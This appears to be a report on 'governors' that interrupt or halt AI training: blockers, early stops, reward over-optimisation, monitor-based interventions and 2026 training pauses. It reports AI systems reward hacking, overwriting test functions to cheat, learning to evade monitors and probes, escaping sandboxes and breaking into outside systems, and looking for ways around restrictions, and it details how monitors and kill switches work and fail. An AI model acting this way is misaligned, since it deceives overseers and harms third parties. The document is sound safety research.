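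This network, the Blocker, had to miss as few catastrophes as possible, so Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low threshold. A low threshold causes many false alarms, and too many would make learning impossible, so the next step is to raise it until the learner can learn the game.

With oversight, the learner played Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without oversight. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, blocking cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

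An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. The learner could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another: it ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Training a learner against a monitor can teach it to pass the monitor's checks rather than stop the behaviour.

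Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the learner still needs the Blocker once it has learned to avoid catastrophes. In Pong, the learner still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred games after mastering the game. The rate fell to zero only when they stopped its learning and made it always choose its preferred action. They attribute this to the learner gradually forgetting how bad a catastrophe is when it rarely meets one. The problem may therefore return if a governor stops monitoring once the learner behaves well.

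The human time needed is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to label one frame, N is the number of examples of catastrophes required, and ρ is the number of frames watched for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, for a total of about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with a learner that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. It is therefore much cheaper to collect examples of failure early in training, while failures are common.

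### Early aborts and emergency stops

To reduce the time people spend resetting a robot by hand after failed attempts, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together in *Leave no Trace*. One attempts the task and the other returns the robot to its starting position. Before the first policy takes each action, the second estimates how well it could still return the robot afterwards. If the estimate is below a minimum, the second policy takes over before the action happens, which is called an early abort.

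All the tests were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a task where a robot arm pushed a puck, a higher minimum reduced them by 33% with almost no loss of reward. Compared with ordinary training, which resets after every attempt, the method learned the puck task a little more slowly but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running animal on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and reached a higher reward, perhaps because the animal spent less time stuck at the bottom.

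Aborting too readily can prevent learning altogether. Eysenbach and colleagues used several estimates of whether the learner could return, each from a separately trained network. In the grid world, when the minimum acceptable estimate was high, aborting whenever any one estimate or the average fell below it stopped the learner from exploring. Aborting only when all the estimates fell below it still let the learner explore efficiently. In the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

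These false alarms tend to persist because the learner never observes what would have happened without the abort. If the robot can return from a position but is estimated to be unable to, aborting every time keeps it from gathering the evidence that would correct the estimate. Ziegler's blocked retries persisted for the same reason.

In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) use emergency stops to keep the learner from exploring unpromising situations. They record which situations an expert reaches while doing the task, and end the attempt with no further reward whenever the learner goes anywhere else. The stops can be used with any reinforcement-learning method.

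Excluding situations that the expert sometimes needs can make the result worse, and Ainsworth and colleagues put a limit on how much. Let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits situation s during an attempt. If an attempt lasts H steps and each step earns at most 1, the best policy under the emergency stops earns at most

H × (sum of h(s) over the excluded situations)

less than the expert. For example, if H is 100 and the excluded probabilities add up to 0.01, the loss is at most 1 point out of a possible 100. The sum is also an upper limit on how often the emergency stop would interrupt the expert. In effect, the bound multiplies a false-alarm rate by the most that a false alarm can cost.

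On FrozenLake, a grid in which the learner often slips sideways, excluding the half of the positions that the expert was least likely to visit made learning much faster and lowered the final result only slightly. Excluding too many positions cut out some that the learner needed to reach the goal. In one test, ten recorded attempts by the expert were enough to choose which positions to exclude. Emergency stops also helped a simulated running animal, which otherwise often settled for flipping over and scooting along. A developer worried about the loss in final performance can use emergency stops early in training and then remove them.

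### Learned governors and the return of control

More recent work on robots has begun to train the governor as well. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy. The agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person available as a backstop. This could greatly reduce the need for human supervision, but it is hard to keep a governor within a false-alarm budget when it changes throughout the run, because any calibration applies only to an earlier version of it.

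RLIF, an earlier method that *UniIntervene++* discusses, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. This is useful when the supervisor can tell that something is wrong but can't demonstrate the right action well. However, it also penalises the learner for false alarms, which could make it avoid good behaviour that worries the supervisor.

An interruption can also do harm after it ends, even if the learner has finished training. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies have a memory of recent events. When a pilot or safety system takes over, the policy's memory keeps updating from manoeuvres it didn't choose. Once the policy regains control, the altered memory leads to different actions, which change the flight path and everything the drone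 observes next. Interruptions therefore increased the risk of a later collision, even when the override itself was safe.

Conrad and colleagues redesigned the policy's memory to account for interruptions. Their best version had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than an ordinary policy with memory, and performed no worse when it was not interrupted.

Agents that run on language models can have a similar problem. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions. An agent that resumes after a governor has altered its work could make the same mistake, although the study did not test safety stops. It therefore helps to tell the agent what the governor changed and to watch it closely for the next few steps. A cooldown is a poor choice for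 agents and drones that have just regained control, because it would prevent the governor from intervening during that period.

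## When should a governor stop a learner that is optimising the wrong thing?

A model can get worse at what its designers want while training runs smoothly and its score rises. The score is only a proxy objective, and a learner that optimises it hard enough may find ways to raise it without improving quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example in which a language model trained on medical questions and earned reward for meeting the points on a checklist. For about 240 steps, its reward and its score on a separate medical benchmark rose together. The benchmark score then peaked at 31.2% and was lower by step 600, while the reward went on rising to 72%. A governor that monitored only the loss or the reward would not have detected the decline.

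Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the learner exploits a particular loophole. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How true reward rises and falls

Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large reward model, a neural network that scores responses. They treated its scores as the true reward and used them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the true reward.

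They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved a model. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the optimised model's responses y, where π(y) is the optimised model's probability of giving that response and π₀(y) is the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the optimised model is ten times as likely as the starting model to give each of its responses, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

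With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed one of two curves:

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger β makes the true reward turn down sooner. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

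Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The true reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when choosing from about 147 responses. Choosing from 1,000 lowers the true reward to 0.95, and choosing from 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, lowers it to 0.66. The proxy's score for the chosen response keeps rising as n increases.

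The curve for reinforcement learning also shows how much reward bad timing loses. A run that stops at u times the ideal distance keeps a share u(1 − log u) of the peak reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so u is roughly the length of the run relative to the ideal. A false alarm that stops the run at half the ideal length therefore loses about 15% of the possible gain. Running for twice the ideal length loses 39%, and running for 2.7 times loses all of it. On a curve this smooth, a governor can stop a run fairly early or slightly late without losing much reward.

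### What newer experiments find

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. But an imperfect proxy does not always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy scores every response too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The errors matter only if optimisation favours the responses that the proxy overrates.

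In some recent experiments, true reward levels off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against two proxies. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in true reward, but true reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this small fall to a KL penalty, a common safeguard that subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. True reward fell further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

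A plateau in average quality can hide a behaviour that is getting much worse. One proxy favoured displays of diligence over answers. Training against it raised the share of simple factual questions that the two models left unanswered from 10% and 21% to 67% and 98%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The other proxy favoured confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. A governor that monitors only an overall quality score could miss both problems, so it also needs tests for specific behaviours.

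More preference data delays over-optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data raises the useful K by at most about 2.3. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a true reward from a 70-billion-parameter model, the peak closely followed the predicted √(log M). For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted almost equally well.

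### Stopping when the proxy's returns diminish

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function has one direction in which reward rises fastest. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

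Optimisation first moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the point reaches a face of the shape, it cannot go straight on, so it slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

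The rule assumes that the proxy's direction is at most an angle θ from the true reward's. If the point is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be moving at up to φ + θ to the true reward's. The true reward is certain not to fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. The proxy gains ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R‖ is the fastest possible gain, so the rule stops at the first step for which

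(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < ‖R‖ sin θ.

With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy is increasing at less than half its maximum rate. If the point hits a face and slides along it at 50° to the proxy's direction, the proxy increases at 64% of its maximum rate and training continues. If the next face turns the point to 70°, the rate drops to 34%. The true reward's direction could now be 100° from the point's direction of movement, in which case the true reward would be falling, so training stops.

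If θ is large enough, the true reward never falls before the governor stops the learner. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops the learner as soon as any of the possible true rewards within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of them would still be rising.

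The rule is not practical for a language model because it requires counting how often each situation occurs, and there are far too many possible situations. But a governor could use the same idea as a warning that takes little compute. If the proxy reward starts to rise less per unit of change in the model's behaviour, the governor could trigger a more demanding evaluation of true quality instead of stopping the run.

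### Holding back part of the goal

Machine-learning developers detect overfitting by testing a model on data held out from training. Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* applies this idea to goals. The designer describes the desired outcome in many overlapping ways, gives some of the descriptions to an AI planner as its target, and keeps the rest for validation. If a plan made only for the target also passes validation, the target is probably sound. If it fails, the designer should rework the target.

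Suppose the target is a cup of hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. The validation list might require normal energy use in the house, no change in the number of people there, no loud noises, and use of the kitchen kettle. A plan that delivers the coffee in some bizarre way will probably fail one of these tests.

Gillen acknowledges that a designer who keeps reworking the target until a plan passes is in effect training on the validation list. Gillen also acknowledges that a planner with information about the test may plan to get round it, and proposes dealing with this by giving the agent a conditional goal. The agent would pursue the target if it is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. To check whether it is, the agent simulates a planner that pursues only the target and has no information about validation, and tests whether the resulting plan would pass.

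One commenter objected that clever solutions and exploited loopholes differ only in whether we like the result, so a test that blocks loopholes will also block clever solutions. Gillen replied that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, so a validation list that contains only things people really want would not block good solutions. The commenter accepted redundant tests of this kind if a shutdown leads people to investigate, but warned against tests that only describe what the designer expects a solution to look like. The kettle test is an example, because an agent that makes perfectly good coffee in a microwave would fail it and cause a false alarm.

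Another commenter doubted that the agent would leave the test alone, since an agent that prefers carrying out some plan to shutting down has a reason to make that plan pass. Gillen compared the agent to a patient who hopes for a negative medical test but doesn't tamper with it, because the result determines the right treatment. The commenter replied that the patient wants the truth because it serves the patient's own goals, whereas an agent would want it only if it already cared about what people really want. Gillen's answer works if the agent's goal depends on whether the target really is correct, since faking the test would not change that, but it fails if the goal depends on the test result. Gillen concedes that building the right condition into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

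A training governor can use the simpler part of the proposal, because it can keep its evaluations out of the reward. Held-out tests can still give wrong results. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for finished models, uses hidden test cases to detect programs that cheat on the visible ones, but some legitimate programs failed the hidden cases and some cheating programs passed them.

### Stopping when the held-out score falls

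The simplest triggered stop ends a run when its held-out score drops. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule in a simulated computing cluster where most jobs trained language models against a reward model. The rule stops one of these runs after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from noise. The table compares the rule with two alternatives.

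| Rule | Over-optimising runs stopped | False-alarm rate | Computation spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Two declines in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Stop 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% | 19.5% |
| Stop when the training loss flattens | 38.3% | 24.7% | 32.4% |

The false-alarm rates appear to count other kinds of job as healthy runs, which makes the rates look lower. The fixed stop ended every healthy reward-model run, so its false-alarm rate among those runs was 100%. The rate for two declines among the same runs was about 2.3%. The training loss was a poor signal because it flattened at about the same point in healthy and over-optimising runs.

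These error rates come from invented training curves and would probably be worse in real runs. When the noise in the simulated scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule detected 88.9% of over-optimising runs, with a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. At 0.12, it detected 69.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 14.0%. Plateaus like those in Wang and colleagues' runs would also trigger the rule often, because three successive scores that differ only by independent noise fall in descending order one time in six. Stopping on a plateau does little harm if quality has stopped improving for good, but it ends the run too soon if quality would have risen again.

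Testing more often may be worth the extra computation. With a test after every 15% of the run, the two-decline rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computation, because the run was nearly over by the time two declines had occurred. The rule saved 24.1% with a test after every 5%.

Some evidence from real training suggests that a triggered stop can produce a better model than a permanent restriction. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, an older language model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting model beat both a model trained the ordinary way and one trained with a permanent KL penalty. The gain may depend on how well the size of the penalty was chosen.

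After an alarm, the governor also has to decide which checkpoint to restore. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that hacking happened but doesn't reliably show when it began. Evaluators need to find the part of training where hacking rises sharply. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the onset before a run starts, using a few earlier runs for reference. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack the reward, so a governor that waited for that point would act too late.

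### KL caps and quantilizers

A fixed limit on optimisation needs no alarm. The simplest is a KL cap, which stops a model from moving more than a chosen distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the true reward depended on how far the model had moved and not on the size of the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

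A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation in another way. It starts from a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm that is never negative,

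expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. The bound holds even if the disaster scores highest on the proxy. Best-of-n selection has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because a response can be selected only if it is among the n the model writes.

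A KL cap gives much weaker protection against rare disasters because it limits an average. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, but a cap of 4.6 would allow a model to raise the probability of the same disaster from one in a million to about 38% if the proxy rewarded it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a related bound for learners that receive false rewards in some situations. Suppose 1,000 situations appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but 10 of them really give nothing. A learner that divides its time equally among them earns at least 0.891 (0.99 × 0.9) on average. A learner that seeks the highest apparent reward may settle in one of the 10 and earn nothing.

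These guarantees are only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from and how a designer would choose the acceptable risk. Loosening the limit may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. A KL cap is similarly hard to set, because its best value depends on the proxy and on how much data was used to build it.

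A fixed cap restricts every run, including those that would have kept improving. Suppose 20 out of 100 runs would over-optimise. A cap prevents this but lowers the final score of each of the other 80 runs by 5 points, for a total loss of 400 points. A triggered stop with a 5% false-alarm rate ends 4 of the 80 healthy runs too soon, losing 10 points on each. If it also misses 2 of the 20 bad runs, losing 20 points on each, the total loss is 80 points, much less than with the cap. But if each missed failure lost 500 points, the total would be 1,040 and the cap would be better. A designer can also combine the two, using a loose cap against extreme changes and a triggered stop for ordinary over-optimisation.

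### Acting on suspicious responses instead of the whole run

In reinforcement learning, a governor can act on single responses, so a false alarm can do far less harm than stopping the run. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the model had to solve programming problems but could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model ended up cheating in all ten runs.

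One type of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a larger language model that judged each response. In the basic set-up, each monitor had a threshold intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate, and flagged responses lost reward. In most runs the model still learned to cheat, partly because it learned to evade the monitors.

Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even when they were right only 70% of the time. A model cannot learn to exploit random mistakes. Four language models were about equally accurate as judges before training, but the more capable ones tended to remain more reliable during it. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was.

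The rewards in this task explain why a governor can afford many false alarms. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and a flagged response lost 3. Let t be the share of cheating responses that the monitor flags, f the share of honest ones, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. Cheating then earns 3.5 − 3t on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f. Honesty pays better if

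t − f > 1 − s.

With t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and s = 0.35, cheating earns 0.8 and honesty earns 1.25. By this rule, a more sensitive threshold increases honesty's advantage whenever it raises the detection rate by more percentage points than the false-alarm rate. Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors with high false-alarm rates, because small penalties and insensitive thresholds failed to prevent cheating. But with the largest penalty, set in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

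Screening is a milder intervention that drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would discard about 13 honest responses from a batch of 256. When probes flagged the responses, screening stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activations, though some runs still cheated in ways the probe had never detected. Screening had no benefit when language-model judges flagged the responses.

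Easier problems also help, since they raise s. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on an easier set of problems learned to cheat.

Wong and colleagues then combined more sensitive thresholds, easier problems, and either screening (when the monitor was a probe) or a more capable judge. They tested this on two other tasks. In one, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the other by filling biographies with invented facts. The table gives the change in the rate of reward hacking compared with no monitor.

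| Task and monitor | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, the improved probe lowered performance by only 1.2 points, and the improved judge did not lower it. In the biography task, the probe detected 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

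If checking every response is impractical, a governor can check a random sample. Wang and colleagues tested audits that replaced a response's proxy reward with its true reward and added a penalty if the proxy reward was too far above the true one. They made the penalty larger in proportion as audits became rarer. Auditing 2% of responses with heavy penalties barely improved the final model, which beat the starting model in 67.2% of comparisons, against 66.6% without audits. Auditing 20% with light penalties raised this to 71.4%. Rare, very large penalties may work less well because they let a few responses dominate an update.

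Auditing responses on which two proxies disagreed did at least as well, at 73.1%, and needed fewer than half as many checks. But the number of checks was harder to control. The threshold was meant to select 5% of responses, but it selected 8.2% as the model changed during training.

All of these training experiments used small models and failures that the researchers already knew how to recognise. Failures are harder to detect when they are unfamiliar or spread over many steps. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines eleven datasets of reward hacking, language models achieved AUROCs of 0.817 to 0.962 on the main test. The four best models were less accurate on two of the datasets. *RH-Detect* identifies long tasks with software tools as the area that most needs work.

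## When should a developer pause a whole training run?

When a failure is unfamiliar, a developer may not know which responses to screen out or which checkpoint to restore, so the safest choice may be to pause the whole run and investigate. Software can halt a run within seconds, but people have to judge whether the alarm was right, what to repair and when to restart, so they are part of the governor too.

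The failures that led to pauses in 2026 could also harm people outside the company. During reinforcement learning, language models now practise tasks by writing and running code in a sandbox, an environment that should be cut off from other computers. A model that gets out can reach other organisations' systems, and rolling it back to an earlier version does not undo anything it did outside the sandbox.

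### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused parts of their training. OpenAI describes its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

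OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause ended on 1 October.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Unauthorised access to real systems during security tests | A model in training reached the internet |
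| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks; some security tests | Reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days |
| What continued | Smaller runs and evaluations, work on products | Training in lower-risk environments | Work on less capable models |
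| Condition for restarting | New requirements for security, monitoring and alignment in place | A new monitor in place; for some environments, a manual review as well | Repairs to flaws that tests had uncovered, no live internet access |
| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays" to research, without a figure | None | A competitive cost, without a figure |

Neither company stopped all its training, as the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted its largest one, and Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed after most of its reinforcement learning had resumed.

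The cost of pausing a training run is hard to estimate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computation OpenAI used to investigate the July incident at $4 million to $15 million, but this excludes the cost of the delay. If a run used 50,000 GPUs, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste 16.8 million GPU-hours, or about $34 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The loss is smaller if the GPUs can do other work during the pause.

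All three pauses followed actual incidents, so we can learn little from them about how often an automatic trigger would stop training needlessly. A pause can also be broader than necessary even when the alarm is right. In September, OpenAI paused its other runs as well as the affected one, and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped, which suggests that other runs were at risk. But OpenAI also reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. A narrower pause might therefore have been enough, though OpenAI could not have known this before the tests.

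Anthropic has since slowed its training without an alarm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company said it had delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

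### From an alarm to a pause

The procedure that OpenAI described in August turns an alarm into a pause in four steps:

1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass on anything suspicious.
2. More powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity.
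3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Because the last step pauses the run if doubt remains, the number of needless pauses depends on both the false-alarm rate and how quickly staff can investigate. If staff receive 20 false alarms in a year and clear 16 in time, the other four cause pauses. Better logs and investigation tools could reduce that number without making the monitor less sensitive.

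Without the automated investigators, staff would face far too many false alarms. If the models generate a billion tokens a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a million, there are 1,000 false flags a day. If the investigators dismiss 99% of them, ten a day still reach the staff, which is too many if each could stop a run. The investigators would have to dismiss about 99.97% to reduce that to two a week.

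OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors. The two OpenAI pauses totalled 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Constant monitoring may therefore use more compute than occasional pauses, although a pause also delays the next model.

The evidence that the monitors detect real failures is encouraging. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, it flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A monitor that flagged everything would have done at least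 as well, because these results measure only how quickly the system detected two known failures.

Once someone decides to stop a job, OpenAI can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds, using a system introduced in its *Control Room* in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identification number, and that the software running the models checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software stops producing output. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, so the shutdown works even if a researcher hasn't written a working stop button.

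If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. This is a sensible default when a model might interfere with its own monitoring, but it makes every breakdown a false alarm for all research jobs at once. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, research inference would still stop for about 43 minutes a month. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Those two figures would show better than any of the published ones whether the disruption from automatic pauses is tolerable.

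### Who decides when to restart?

Before any of the training pauses, OpenAI paused staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, after the model repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and replayed some of the earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged to be minor, so OpenAI restored limited access.

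The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. Letting the user decide is reasonable for a single session, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. But users who see many false alarms may start to approve everything.

Restarting a large training run calls for more evidence, and OpenAI wants to collect it in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety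 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

Under OpenAI's proposed rules, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should have live monitoring that misses very little, and alerts that reach someone on call and can pause a run automatically. A run should also pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A false alarm at night could then stop training because nobody was awake to respond, so a developer that adopts this rule has to pay for round-the-clock staff or accept some needless pauses.

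The same report says that several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. This stops more unsafe runs but also holds up more safe ones, as does letting any one of three monitors trigger an intervention. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run would also cover its safety. That would give them a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, though their employer would still want its next model.

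By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Two outside safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

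A restart condition is easier to enforce if the developer writes it down before there is pressure to resume. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks a model practises on and the programs that score it) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring, and required a new certificate before any repaired environment could return to training. Anthropic has not said how many flagged environments turned out to be sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

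### Going back and trying again

After pausing a run, a developer can return to an earlier stage of training. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes this the centre of a plan for aligning AI systems with roughly human-level abilities. Under this plan, the developer tests the model for misalignment several times during fine-tuning, using many different methods. If a test finds warning signs, the developer looks for the cause, goes back as far as necessary, changes the training and tries again. The developer repeats this until no test finds warning signs, and continues monitoring the model after release.

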